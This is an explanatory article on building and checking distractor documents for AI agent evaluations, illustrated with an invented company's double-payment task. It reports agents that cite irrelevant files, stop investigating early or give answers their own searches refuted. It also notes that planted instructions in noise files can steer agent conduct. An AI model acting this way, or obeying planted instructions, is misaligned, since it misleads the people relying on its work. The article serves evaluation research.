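# Distractor documents in agent evaluations: how to design them, check them and score them

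## What distractors are and what they test

In tests of AI agents, a distractor is a document that has no bearing on the correct answer but that the evaluator places among the documents the agent needs. Some researchers call distractors noise documents. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, such as searching, opening files or sending messages, and decides after each step what to do next. Most of what an agent could open in an office or on the web is irrelevant to its question, and an agent that cannot tell which files are relevant will eventually base an answer on the wrong one. Distractors reproduce this difficulty in a test, in a form the evaluator controls.

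### The parts of an agent evaluation

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. Evaluators run several trials because a model's output varies between runs. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including every tool call and result. A grader, which can be a program, another language model or a person, scores either the transcript or the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. The transcript and the outcome can differ. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

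In a test of document use, the agent gets a question, a collection of documents, and tools to search and read them. The evaluator fixes the correct answer beforehand. Suppose that an invented company, Marlow Instruments, wants to know whether it paid any supplier twice in the third quarter of 2025. The agent has 60 files, one tool that searches them and another that opens them one at a time. The question needs a precise definition of a double payment, which here means two payments for the same invoice, both made between July 1 and September 30, neither of which the supplier had reversed by the end of September. The agent must also name the invoice, because a yes-or-no guess would be right half the time.

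The instructions also guarantee that the 60 files include every credit note Marlow received in the quarter. Without that guarantee, the agent could never rule out a reversal recorded somewhere else. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, follows the same rule because an item's absence from a search result does not prove that the item does not exist.

Six of the files are evidence. The payment register for the quarter lists two equal payments to Tarn Packaging and two equal payments to Corvane Freight, but no invoice numbers. Those are on four remittance slips, which Marlow sent to its suppliers to show what each payment covered. Both Tarn payments were for invoice T-311, and both Corvane payments were for C-908. The sixth file is a credit note in which Corvane reverses the second payment. The correct answer is therefore yes, invoice T-311 only.

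An agent given only these six files would still have to match payments to invoices and understand a credit note. But the test could not show whether the agent selects, because there would be nothing to reject. An agent that opens and trusts everything would look the same as a careful one. The other 54 files, all distractors, are there to separate the two. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that clean benchmarks give a misleading picture of what models can do. It uses 11 existing datasets in four versions: without distractors, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a text written to resemble the question's subject. The clean version is still useful as a comparison, because if an agent fails when given only the six evidence files, distractors did not cause the failure.

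### Evidence, distractors and misleading documents

An evidence document helps establish the correct answer or justify the correct action, while a distractor does neither. A hard negative is a distractor that closely resembles evidence in topic or wording but differs from it on a point the task depends on. A random distractor is one the evaluator chose without regard to the task's topic. Many files in a realistic folder, such as Marlow's contract with Tarn, fall between the two. A misleading document states a wrong answer to the task as fact, so it conflicts with the evidence.

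| File | Contents | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Payment register, third quarter 2025 | Two payments of €4,180 to Tarn Packaging; two of €2,650 to Corvane Freight | Evidence |
| Four remittance slips | Invoice T-311 for both Tarn payments; invoice C-908 for both Corvane payments | Evidence |
| Credit note from Corvane, September 12 | Reversal of the second payment for C-908 | Evidence |
| Bank letter, April 2025 | Two payments to Pell Office Supplies for one invoice | Hard negative |
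| Canteen menu, September 2025 | Lunches | Random distractor |
| Accounts memo, October 2025 | A statement that Marlow paid no supplier twice in the third quarter | Misleading document |

The bank letter matches the question in everything except the quarter. The memo would be a sixty-first file, in a separate version of the test, because it presents a different problem. An agent can dismiss the canteen menu just by noticing that it is irrelevant, but to dismiss the memo it has to weigh a colleague's flat statement against a register and two slips and decide which to believe.

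Researchers define "distractor" differently. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates supporting evidence, irrelevant documents and "distractors", but its "distractors" include both hard negatives and misleading documents, which the definitions above keep separate. One of its examples is a hard negative, a document about the 2006 version of a carbon-accounting standard for a question about the 2018 version. Another is a misleading document, a sports blog with the wrong number of teams for the 2026 World Cup for a question about FIFA's official figure. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber) uses "distractor" only for near-misses and calls everything else irrelevant content. A finding that "distractors" do great harm, or hardly any, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the documents contained.

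The credit note is easy to mistake for a distractor because it records no double payment. Without it, though, the remaining files support a different answer, that Marlow paid both T-311 and C-908 twice. A document that rules out a false lead is therefore evidence too. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) builds many of its 750 tasks around this situation. In these tasks, a customer's refund request looks fraudulent on the first screen, and the facts that clear the customer are in an order history the agent has to open. The Marlow task asks for invoice numbers because an agent that only had to answer yes or no could overlook the credit note and still score full marks.

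This suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether removing a file would change the correct answer or the case for it. Removing the credit note would, but removing the April letter would not. If two files establish the same fact, the evaluator has to remove both together. In *DRNOISE*, for example, each task has two separate chains of records that lead to the same answer, so removing only one chain would not change the answer. The test also does not detect misleading documents, because removing them does not change the correct answer either. To find those, the evaluator has to ask separately whether the file contains an answer that conflicts with the evidence.

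A document's resemblance to the evidence does not determine whether it is a distractor. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on jobs such as refunding a duplicate charge, counts a fact as established only if the agent found it for the right item. Reading $49.99 on one charge does not establish the amount of another charge, even when the amounts are equal. By the same reasoning, a Corvane credit note for €2,650 against a different invoice would be a hard negative, even though it would look almost identical to the real one. *DuMateBench* (2026), which tests agents in reconstructed workspaces, adds stale intermediate outputs, duplicate records and irrelevant documents as noise, without altering the inputs the task requires. But a second copy of the register in the Marlow folder would still be evidence, and a grader that treated it as noise would wrongly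 penalize an agent for reading it.

### Precision, recall and three ways to fail

Evidence precision and evidence recall measure how well an agent selects documents. Precision is the share of the documents the agent relied on that were evidence, and recall is the share of the evidence documents that the agent relied on. If the agent bases its answer on the register, the two Tarn slips and the April bank letter, its precision is three in four, because three of those four documents are evidence, and its recall is three in six, because six evidence documents were available. An evaluator needs both figures because an agent that relied on all 60 files would have perfect recall but a precision of one in ten, while an agent that relied on the register alone would have perfect precision but miss five of the six evidence documents. Opening a document doesn't count as relying on it, because a careful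 agent may well open the April letter, see the date and put it aside.

An agent can do better on evidence recall and still cite many distractors. In *Dr-CiK* (2026), a benchmark in which agents gather documents to support a forecast, OpenAI's agent Codex kept mostly to documents from the right task, which helps to explain its higher evidence recall. But it also cited many distractors written for that same task.

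A wrong answer can have at least three causes. The agent may miss evidence. If it never opens the credit note, it reports C-908 along with T-311. It may rely on a distractor and report the April payments to Pell. Or it may find all the evidence but reason badly from it, for example by reading the credit note as a discount on a later shipment, and again report both T-311 and C-908. The first and third agents give the same wrong answer, and only their transcripts differ. Better search would help the first but not the third. Yao and colleagues also object to scoring final answers alone for this reason, and add that a correct answer may come from the model's memory or a lucky search.

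Sakib and colleagues therefore score the stages separately: whether the agent visited the required pages, whether its stated reasoning fits the known facts, and whether its decision was right. They tested eight models in three domains, and decisions scored higher than reasoning in 22 of the 24 combinations. On forum moderation tasks, Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7 percent for decisions and 30.3 percent for reasoning. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which gave partial credit for nearly correct decisions. Even so, many correct decisions evidently did not rest on a correct account of the evidence.

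The stage at which agents fail seems to depend on the task. Lin and colleagues found that most failures began before the reasoning stage. When agents should have investigated and then taken no action, they stopped investigating too early in 21.7 to 62.9 percent of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. On tasks with a single action, agents that acted after collecting all the required evidence succeeded at least 93 percent of the time in nine of ten configurations. *DRNOISE* examines three transcripts closely, and the results are more mixed. In one, the agent stopped before it had enough evidence to settle the question. In the other two, it gave the false answer after its own searches had returned records refuting that answer.

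### Where the idea comes from

The word "distractor" has long been used in examinations for the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. *Automatic distractor generation in multiple-choice questions*, a literature review, traces the format to a silent-reading test in Kansas in 1916. Examination distractors already had to meet the most important requirement, which is plausibility. Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery point out in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* that nobody selects an obviously wrong option, and that including one makes the question worse. The analogy is inexact because a wrong option in an examination is itself a candidate answer, which makes it more like the accounts memo than the canteen menu.

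The term "hard negative" comes from document retrieval, the field behind search engines. A negative is a document that does not answer a given query, and a hard negative is one that a search system is likely to rank highly anyway. Developers use hard negatives to train and test search systems.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) brought distractors into reading tests. Its questions were meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The "distractor setting" mixed those two paragraphs with eight others that shared words and word pairs with the question. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) showed that a model could do well in this setting without combining paragraphs. A model that read each paragraph separately scored 67 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer out of 100. That was about as good as the best systems of the time.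 The same model's score fell to 38 when it had to draw on all of Wikipedia. Eight distractors may have been too few to confuse it, though some of the fall could also have come from searches that missed the right paragraph.

In Greg Kamradt's 2023 needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one sentence in a very long, unrelated text and asks the model to retrieve it. The slides *LLM Context Length Testing* report a run on GPT-4 with 15 positions for the sentence and 15 lengths of text, up to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Retrieval began to fail in the longer texts when the sentence lay between 10 and 50 percent of the way down. Because such filler is random, a model can often find the sentence by matching words. Hong and colleagues made the task harder by adding decoys that closely resemble the hidden sentence. Their hidden sentence gives the best writing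 tip from a college classmate, and each decoy changes one element: a professor's tip, the worst tip, a tip from high school, or a tip the writer no longer believes in.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) combined these strands in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test for agents that do research by searching. They had a language model split each of 830 difficult questions into about seven simpler ones, ran those through a web search, and kept the results as hard negatives. Each question has on average 6.1 evidence documents and 76 negatives, fairly close to Marlow's 6 and 54. These documents are part of a collection of about 100,000 that all the questions share.

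### What changes when the reader is an agent

In the distractor setting of *HotpotQA*, and in the needle test, the model receives all the text at once. An agent chooses what to open, often because there is too much to read. *AGORA* (2026), for example, is a benchmark built from workplace archives. It has 9,664 documents containing 372 million tokens, with the evidence for each question thinly scattered among unrelated material. Because the agent chooses what to open, a distractor can do harm by changing where it looks next, which was not possible in the older tests. After reading the April bank letter, Marlow's agent might run four searches on Pell Office Supplies, or it might decide that it has found the double payment and stop before opening the register.

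Distractors have lengthened agents' searches in one study and shortened them in another. Lin and colleagues withheld a decisive record from 43 cases and then added irrelevant records to what the agent saw. Agents made 1.0 to 1.2 more look-ups per run, with no demonstrated change in how often they acted. In *DRNOISE*, one misleading document reduced GPT-5.4's searches from 7.1 to 4.5 per task, and the share of its runs that retrieved a complete chain of true records fell from 45 percent to 16 percent. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the distinction between the two kinds of file, because a misleading document gives the agent a ready-made answer and therefore a reason to stop searching, while an irrelevant record leaves the question open.

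## Choosing the kinds of distractor and producing them

An evaluator learns most from a distractor with a single fault chosen in advance. If an agent relies on the April bank letter, which differs from the evidence only in its dates, it probably did not check the dates. If the letter were also about a different company, the evaluator could not tell which difference the agent had missed. A written specification therefore comes before collecting or writing any files.

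### Specifying a hard negative

For each hard negative, the specification records what the file shares with the evidence and the one constraint from the question that it fails. The Marlow question has five constraints: the payer, the two payments, the single invoice, the quarter and the absence of a reversal. The entry for the April letter would list the quarter as the failed constraint and the other four as shared features. Each entry should also record where an agent can see the failure, which in this case is in the letter itself.

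Yao and colleagues keep a similar record for every distractor they wrote for *DelegSearchBench*, their test of 429 questions. The record lists the evidence the distractor imitates, the fact that differs, and a "discriminating constraint", the difference that lets a careful reader reject the document. That difference must concern something the question specifies, such as the year, the company or the source. In one of their examples, the question asks about a company's revenue in the third quarter of 2023. The same company's report for the third quarter of 2022 is a valid distractor because the question specifies the year.

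To test whether an agent checks details, a distractor must bear on the fact in question, not just share its topic. Yao and colleagues therefore rule out a blog post about ticket sales for their question about the number of World Cup teams. An article about the company's new headquarters would be just as useless for the revenue question. Such pages can still serve as ordinary distractors, and *DelegSearchBench* has a separate group of irrelevant documents.

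The rule also prevents unfair marking. If the question specified only "third-quarter revenue", the 2022 report would answer it as well as the 2023 report, and an agent would not be wrong to use either. Writing the specification often reveals such gaps, which are usually fixed by making the question more specific.

Yao and colleagues also require that a distractor be plausible enough to turn up in the same searches as the evidence, that it not reveal that it is artificial, and that an agent be able to reject it without the evaluator's private notes. To check the last condition, they hid the generator's explanations from three reviewers, who had to find the reason for rejecting each distractor themselves. In 96 of 100 sampled questions, a majority of the reviewers judged every distractor valid. All 100 questions had already passed automatic filters, so this result does not show how often the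 generator wrote a good distractor on the first attempt.

False documents can still meet these conditions. Yao and colleagues, for example, use one type that is a later repost of an official announcement with a key number changed, which is a misleading document in the terms used here. A hard negative should be a true document about something else. The evaluator can ensure this by changing the document's subject and leaving the facts about the real target alone. For instance, a letter about two payments to Pell in April is true of Pell, while a letter stating that Marlow paid invoice T-311 only once is false, whatever its date.

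*Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts unhelpful documents differently, and its labels are easy to misread. Its "distracting" noise is misleading, because a model has replaced key names in an evidence text with wrong ones. "Low quality" noise mixes false statements with thin or badly formatted text. "Inconsequential" noise consists of accurate paragraphs that come from the same Wikipedia page as the evidence but do not contain the answer. "Irrelevant" noise comes from pages that belong to another question. Only the last two types consist entirely of distractors as defined here.

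### The main kinds of distractor

Files from the wrong period, such as the April letter, are the easiest hard negatives to specify, because a date is either in the quarter or outside it. They can also be very hard to reject. For example, Marlow might pay one invoice from Ostrey Metals on June 27 and again on July 2. The two remittance slips would look just like the Tarn slips, and the July payment would appear in the third-quarter register. But the task counts a double payment only if both payments fall in the quarter. If the evaluator had written only "a double payment in the third quarter", the Ostrey slips would have made the answer debatable.

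A wrong-entity file describes the right kind of event but involves a different company, person or item. For example, the folder could contain a letter about a sister company, Marlow Optics, paying a glass supplier twice for one invoice in August 2025. This works only if the question is clearly about Marlow Instruments alone. If it were about "Marlow", an agent could reasonably report the glass supplier. A file about a customer paying Marlow Instruments twice also belongs in this category, because Marlow Instruments received the money instead of paying it.

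Superseded versions are common in real folders. Suppose that on July 7 a clerk draws up a list of payments to make and enters invoice O-52 from Orrin Tools twice, and a corrected list replaces it the next day. The first list shows two payments for one invoice within the quarter, but according to the register, Marlow made only one. Unlike the carbon-accounting question, the Marlow question doesn't specify a version, so the first list is ruled out only because the payments must have taken place. Old versions also tend to repeat parts of the current one. A draft of the register from the end of August might well list a payment to Tarn, which would make the draft partial evidence.

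Files from another project can share the vocabulary of the task without describing any real payment. Marlow's software team is testing a feature that warns of duplicate payments, and its minutes are full of made-up suppliers, invoices and double payments. A search for "duplicate payment" may well rank these minutes above the remittance slips, which do not contain the phrase. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) does the same in invented office email, where messages about one team's "Dashboard 2.0" compete with messages about another team's "Reporting Dashboard".

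A similar case that has an innocent explanation tests whether the agent reads to the end. In an email thread from August, a clerk reports that Marlow has paid Hollin Cleaning twice, and the bank replies that its website showed one payment twice. Sakib and colleagues give an example from online retail, where a customer order raised the same kind of fraud alert as the one under review but turned out to be harmless.

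Such files can become evidence by accident. If the register listed two payments to Hollin, the agent would need the thread to rule out another double payment, so the thread would be evidence, like the Corvane credit note. The register must therefore show only one payment to Hollin, and the thread must contain both the suspicion and the explanation.

The remaining kind is routine office traffic, such as out-of-office replies, maintenance notices and the canteen menu. It needs no failed constraint because it shares nothing with the evidence except the office it comes from. These files are a weak test of judgment, but they give the agent more to search through.

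### Mining real documents

One way to obtain distractors is to search for them, as Chen and colleagues did for *BrowseComp-Plus*. They started from the 1,266 questions in an earlier test of web-browsing agents. That test supplied only questions and answers, so they had to find the evidence before looking for distractors.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for supporting pages. The model returned a table matching each clue in the question to a page and a passage. It produced no usable evidence for 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download every page o3 cited. For the remaining 1,005 questions, 14 student annotators marked the exact passages supporting each clue and decided whether the pages together answered the question. If the pages did not, the annotators searched for replacements for at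 least 20 minutes before giving up. The final set had 830 questions and took more than 400 hours of work.

The hard negatives took far less human effort. GPT-4o wrote the simpler questions, about seven for each original, and a commercial service ran each one through Google and returned up to 100 results. The researchers downloaded the results with the same software they used for the evidence, which helps keep the formatting alike. After they removed duplicates, the whole collection held 100,195 documents. The final average was 76.3 negatives per question, although seven searches with 100 results each could yield 700 pages.

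Splitting the question makes these pages good distractors because each simpler search tends to find pages that satisfy one part of the question and fail the rest. For example, one question asks for the title of a publication on cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication appeared before June 2023 and had three authors, one an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a doctorate. A search for the whole description might return very little, but a search for assistant professors in West Bengal would return many people who fit that clue and none of the others.

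If Marlow were a real company, an evaluator could search its archive in the same way, with queries such as "duplicate payment", "supplier refund" and "credit note September". The results would be authentic, and many would resemble the evidence. But someone would have to read each mined document to find out which constraint it failed. Only then could the evaluator fill in the specification and discard documents that failed several constraints or none.

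The main danger is a file that is meant as a distractor but is actually evidence nobody has recognized. Chen and colleagues don't describe checking the mined pages for evidence their annotators missed. A complete check by hand would have been impractical. The documents average 5,179 words, so the 76 negatives for one question come to about 395,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 26 hours to read them, and about 22,000 hours for all 830 questions.

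The audit by Yao and colleagues gives some idea of how often this happens. Their irrelevant documents are search results left over after a model had chosen the evidence, and other models had already checked them. Reviewers still found wrongly labelled documents in 5 of the 100 sampled questions. Each question had only one or two irrelevant documents, so the same rate per document in a pool of 76 would mean about two pieces of unnoticed evidence per question. The rate could easily be different for *BrowseComp-Plus*, whose pages come from other searches, but a large mined collection probably contains some unnoticed evidence.

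Zhang and colleagues mine existing text for distractors in two simpler ways. For inconsequential noise, they take the paragraphs before and after the evidence on its Wikipedia page and use GPT-4 to check that each is accurate and does not reveal the answer. For irrelevant noise, they take random passages from the pages of a different question. Both methods also work for office files. Other messages from the same mail folder can serve as inconsequential noise because they resemble the evidence in style and subject. Files from another task's folder are easy to use as random distractors once someone has changed the names and dates.

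### Writing distractors with a model

Marlow is invented, so it has no archive to search. Sutradhar and colleagues also lacked an archive, because companies seldom release their internal email, so they had language models write an entire one.

The software starts from a short document, such as a newsletter or a set of release notes, and expands it in stages. It invents a company with 20 to 25 employees, divides a project into 5 to 10 large pieces of work, and divides each of those into 5 to 10 tasks. It then writes a diary of what happened in each task on each working day, and draws the questions and answers from these diaries. It writes the emails only after fixing the answers, and the emails may add detail but may not change any answer. Each of the four resulting archives has 127 to 181 emails and 22 to 28 questions. The agent sees only the emails.

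The software produces the distractors last. For each question, it identifies the people involved, the key facts, and a period of two to seven days before the date of the question. It then writes three kinds of email: routine traffic, messages from an unrelated project with similar vocabulary, and "correction chains", in which a colleague makes a mistake in one message and someone corrects it in a later one.

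Correction chains are not distractors as defined here. The mistaken message is a misleading document, and the correction restates a fact that agrees with the right answer, so it may be evidence. For example, a clerk in Marlow's folder might write that the company paid T-311 once and then correct this to twice, which would give the agent half the answer.

A distractor can make a recorded answer wrong even if it is added after the answers are final, although Sutradhar and colleagues hold that this order preserves the answers "by construction". If a model wrote a credit note from Tarn as the last file, that note would still reverse the second payment for T-311, and the recorded answer would be wrong. The order does have a clear advantage, because the answers rest on the diaries and not on whatever the emails happen to contain. Sutradhar and colleagues also use a model to check whether each correction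 chain or message from another project would change the original answer. Routine traffic passes automatically, on the grounds that it contains no claims about the project. This exemption may be too broad, since some of their questions ask who worked with whom, and an out-of-office reply shows who was away.

Generating distractors with a model gives the evaluator close control. To produce a wrong-period file for Marlow, the evaluator can give a model one of the Tarn slips, the list of features to keep and an instruction to move the dates outside the quarter. The evaluator can also use separate models for separate tasks, as Yao and colleagues did. They used GPT-5.2 to write the questions and answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to write the distractors, so that the habits of one model would not shape both. But their evidence consists of real web pages, and an agent might learn to recognize the generated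 distractors by a difference in style, so length and style need a separate check.

The realism of generated files is harder to judge. Sutradhar and colleagues did not measure how closely their emails resemble real office email, and they left out company jargon and correspondence with people outside the company. Marlow's folder depends on outside correspondence because banks and suppliers write many of the files that matter.

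### Keeping natural clutter

A third source of distractors is the clutter in people's own folders. The 200 tasks in *DuMateBench* come from real sessions on DuMate, a commercial platform for AI agents. For each task, the developers restored the workspace to its state just before the user made the request, including the user's uploaded files and the agent's earlier work. They left out everything from later in the session because it could reveal the solution. If they could not recover the right version of an essential file, they discarded the task. Reviewers also looked for personal data, passwords and confidential material.

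The restored workspaces keep their outdated notes, redundant files, and files with nearly the same name but different contents. These are valuable because nobody planned them to be confusing. An evaluator who invents clutter will tend to produce only the kinds of confusion they can think of, and may miss those found in real folders, such as three versions of a spreadsheet left by an owner in a hurry.

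The amount of natural clutter varies between folders, so for one experiment the developers added more by formula. At the low, medium and high settings, their software used about 35, 65 and 100 percent of the files in a workspace as the basis for distractors, up to a limit of three, six and ten files. Because of these limits, the percentages hold only for small workspaces. In a folder of 60 files, even the high setting would use ten. The software also made more distractors from each file at the higher settings. A fixed random seed makes the clutter reproducible.

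Some of the added files are old versions and backups, but others contain corrupted content or conflicting values, which can mislead an agent. An agent that does worse at the high setting may therefore have trouble with irrelevant files, false ones, or both, and the overall score does not show which.

A different weakness of the original clutter is that nobody knows in advance whether each file is irrelevant, or why. As with mined documents, someone has to read and label the files before the evaluator can learn anything from an agent's use of one.

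### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | Realism | Control | Cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining real documents | High for each document | Low, because the search engine determines how each one differs from the evidence | Low to collect, high to check | Evidence that nobody has recognized |
| Writing with a model | Uncertain, and seldom measured | High | Low per file, but each one needs checking | Contradictions with other files, or a recognizable style |
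| Keeping natural clutter | High for the whole folder | Low for the original files, high for added ones | High, because of privacy review and reconstruction | Files with no known reason for being irrelevant |

Checking mined documents is prohibitively slow for 100,000 web pages but easy for one small folder. If Marlow's 54 distractors average 300 words, a person can read them all in a little over an hour. The time needed for checking is therefore no reason to avoid mined documents in a single task of this size.

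Most of these projects combine methods. *DelegSearchBench* averages 1.56 leftover search results and 4.54 model-written distractors per question, and *DuMateBench* adds generated files to natural clutter. In Sakib and colleagues' test, people chose some of the documents from cases that call for the same kind of work as the task but contain different facts. A separate model wrote the rest, and someone then removed any model-written documents that were implausible or contained real evidence.

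This division of labour makes sense because people who know the work can recognize which past cases are easy to confuse, and such cases are hard to describe to a model in the abstract. Given a good example, a model can quickly produce variations. Sakib and colleagues wanted to stop agents from solving tasks by matching keywords, and an unrelated forum thread that shares words with the post under review is enough for that. The harmless order with the same fraud alert is a harder test, because the agent has to understand why the alert was wrong.

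### Setting the number and the mix

The right number of distractors depends on how the agent receives documents. In the main setting of *DelegSearchBench*, the model gets all of its documents at once, about nine in total, with roughly two irrelevant or misleading documents for each piece of evidence. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the agent has to search, and there are more than 12 negatives for each evidence document, besides the documents for other questions. Marlow's folder has nine distractors per evidence file. An agent could open all 60 files, so the folder tests whether the agent rejects the wrong files more than whether it can find the right ones.

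The search tool's results are a better guide than the ratio. The agents in *BrowseComp-Plus* see five documents per search. If Marlow's tool works the same way, the evaluator can try the obvious searches, such as "duplicate payment" or "paid twice", and look at the first five results. If nearly all of them are evidence, the folder needs more hard negatives. If no sensible search returns any evidence, the test measures the search tool rather than the agent.

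The length of each result also matters. Chen and colleagues cut each result to its first 512 tokens to save money, and calculated that for 86.5 percent of questions, at least one document still contained the answer after the cut. The same cut can remove the detail that rules out a distractor, and that detail has to be somewhere the agent can read it. If the date of the April letter appeared only on its third page, and the agent could see only the first, relying on the letter would be a reasonable mistake.

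The mix of hard negatives and ordinary files depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Hard negatives reveal specific weaknesses, and ordinary files add bulk. Codex's weakness for same-task distractors in *Dr-CiK*, for example, would not have shown up in a folder of canteen menus. But a folder of only hard negatives would look unrealistic. If it showed a company nearly paying a supplier twice on 54 occasions, an agent might reasonably suspect a test.

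Each kind of hard negative should appear several times. An agent that falls for a single wrong-period file may have been careless about dates or may have misread one letter, but with four such files the evaluator can begin to see a pattern. Spares are also useful, because the check for leaks will eliminate some documents. For each question, Zhang and colleagues made 10 versions of the evidence, 10 distracting documents and 7 of each other type, then drew 10 documents from this stock for each run. This let them change the mix without changing the total.

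### A plan for the 54 distractors

The plan for Marlow has 20 hard negatives, four of each kind, along with 22 ordinary business files and 12 items of routine traffic.

| Kind | Number | Files | Why they do not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | 4 | April bank letter about Pell; two remittance slips for one Ostrey invoice, June 27 and July 2; auditor's letter about a double payment in the third quarter of 2024 | At least one payment falls outside the quarter |
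| Wrong entity | 4 | Letter about Marlow Optics and its glass supplier; Marlow Optics remittance slip to Tarn; Corvane credit note for €2,650 against an invoice paid in May; email from a customer who paid Marlow twice | The payer or the invoice is a different one |
| Superseded version | 4 | Payment lists of July 7 and July 8; invoice from Hale Printing, cancelled and reissued; withdrawn 2023 payment procedure with a looser definition of "duplicate" | Marlow made only one payment to Orrin and one to Hale; the question has its own definition |
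| Another project | 4 | Minutes, test report, error report and user guide for the duplicate-payment warning | All the invoices are made up |
| Innocent case | 4 | Email threads about Hollin Cleaning, Kestrel Labels, Dunmore Gas and Sefton Tools | The suspected second payment never took place |
| Ordinary business files | 22 | 4 supplier contracts, 6 purchase orders, 6 delivery notes, 3 price lists, 3 sets of meeting notes | They do not record payments |
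| Routine office traffic | 12 | 3 out-of-office replies, 3 maintenance notices, 2 canteen menus, 2 staff announcements, 2 invitations | They have nothing to do with payments |

The evaluator fixes the answer and the six evidence files before producing any distractors. A model can then write the hard negatives one at a time from their entries in the specification, using a real evidence file as a template. The same model can write the ordinary business files from the register's list of suppliers, so that names and prices agree. For routine traffic, it is simpler to borrow files from another task's folder and change the names and dates.

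The register limits what the other files may contain. It has to list exactly one third-quarter payment each to Ostrey, Orrin, Hale, Hollin, Kestrel, Dunmore and Sefton. If it listed a second payment to any of them, the six evidence files would no longer be enough to answer the question, and a distractor might become the only file that could answer it. The Corvane credit note must clearly name the invoice from May, because a note that gave only the supplier and the amount could be mistaken for a second copy of the real note.

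Twenty files about real or suspected payment errors are still a lot for one small company. The designer can account for them by describing the folder as material the accounts department gathered for a review of double payments. That would explain why old cases, false alarms and the software team's minutes are all in one place, without telling the agent which of them matter.

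## Checking that no distractor gives away or changes the answer

Each of Marlow's 54 distractors has a reason for not counting, but a file can match its plan entry and still contain a stray sentence that spoils the test. A leak is content in a distractor that reveals, implies or changes the correct answer, or that triggers the behaviour being tested. An agent can succeed without finding the evidence if a distractor reveals the answer, and an agent that reasons correctly gets no credit if a distractor changes it. Neither problem is visible in the final scores, so the evaluator has to look for leaks before testing any agent.

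### How distractors leak

| Kind of leak | Example in the Marlow folder |
|---|---|
| Stating the answer | Meeting notes in which the accounts manager reports that Marlow paid invoice T-311 twice in August |
| Paraphrasing the answer | An email in which Tarn's bookkeeper thanks Marlow for settling the summer packaging bill "again" |
| Implying it jointly with another distractor | Meeting notes about recovering a duplicate payment of €4,180, and a Tarn delivery note with €4,180 as the total for invoice T-311 |
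| Revealing it by elimination | A checklist on which an auditor has cleared every supplier except Tarn |
| Making a second answer correct | A bank notice that payments ordered on June 27 went through on July 1 |

The checklist lets an agent ignore Corvane without opening the credit note, even though it doesn't name the invoice. The planned folder could leak in the same way if its files gave an innocent explanation for every supplier except Tarn, because an agent could then choose Tarn by elimination. The contracts and purchase orders prevent this as long as they name several other suppliers for which no file gives such an explanation.

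The bank notice looks like routine traffic and is harmless by itself. But the two Ostrey slips are distractors only because the first payment, on June 27, falls before the quarter. If the notice shows that this payment went through on July 1, an agent could reasonably report the Ostrey invoice as well as T-311. Sutradhar and colleagues approve routine traffic automatically, which could let such a notice through.

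Some evaluations test an agent's conduct instead of its answer. Suppose Marlow's folder contains emails showing that a manager approves payments to a company he secretly owns. The evaluator asks the agent only to summarize the quarter's spending, but wants to see whether it will alert anyone to the fraud. A distractor can make the result unclear if it contains other misconduct, such as a message in which a salesman jokes about padding his travel expenses. If the agent raises an alarm, the evaluator may not know which file caused it.

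A noise document can also contain instructions that influence the agent's actions. If a staff notice includes a request to report suspected fraud to a hotline, an agent that reports the manager may just be following the notice. A request to keep financial matters within the team could discourage reporting. Comparing files with an answer key won't catch either notice, because neither contains an answer. The reviewer has to check whether each file describes anything improper, and whether it encourages or forbids the action under test. Real offices send such notices, and an evaluator who wants to include one should add it deliberately and record it as part of the test.

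### The checks, from cheapest to most expensive

A string search takes seconds. For Marlow, the evaluator would search the distractors for "T-311", for variants such as "T311", and for the amount, with and without the comma. The evaluator would then read each matching file before deciding whether to delete it, since a delivery note from Tarn might mention the invoice without revealing anything about payments.

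In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind on the distractors for 270 questions about long documents. Their software matches only whole words and skips short words and small numbers, which would produce many false matches, so it misses an answer such as "7". Even a search for "7" might miss a document that gives the answer away without containing the number. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how many publications an author has, where the author's web page lists all seven but never gives the total.

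The next check is to ask a model to answer the question from the distractor alone and compare its answer with the reference answer. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only a candidate document's title and abstract, and allowed it to reply that these did not contain enough information. If it gave an answer, they used a second model call to judge whether that answer matched the reference, and removed the candidate if it did. It makes sense to separate answering from judging because a model that already knows the answer may read it into a vague passage.

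The check's main weakness is that it uses only titles and abstracts. The distractors in *MUDDLE* are 10 to 40 pages long, and a number in a table on page 20 would seldom appear in the abstract. Marlow's files are short enough to give the model in full. The evaluator should also ask the question once without any document. If the model can answer correctly from memory or by guessing, a correct answer with a distractor doesn't show that the distractor gave the answer away. A model is unlikely to know or guess an invented invoice number, but it can often answer questions about the real world without a document.

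Luo and colleagues also required each distractor's word overlap with the source document to be below 0.45. They measured overlap as the number of distinct words two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. The limit removes near-copies of the source, which would probably contain the answer, but it is a poor test for other leaks. If two remittance slips each have 40 distinct words and share 34 of them, their overlap is 34 divided by 46, or 0.74. The rule would reject an Ostrey slip for resembling a Tarn slip, even though that resemblance makes it a good hard negative. A leak such as a one-line email reporting that T-311 went out twice would easily pass.

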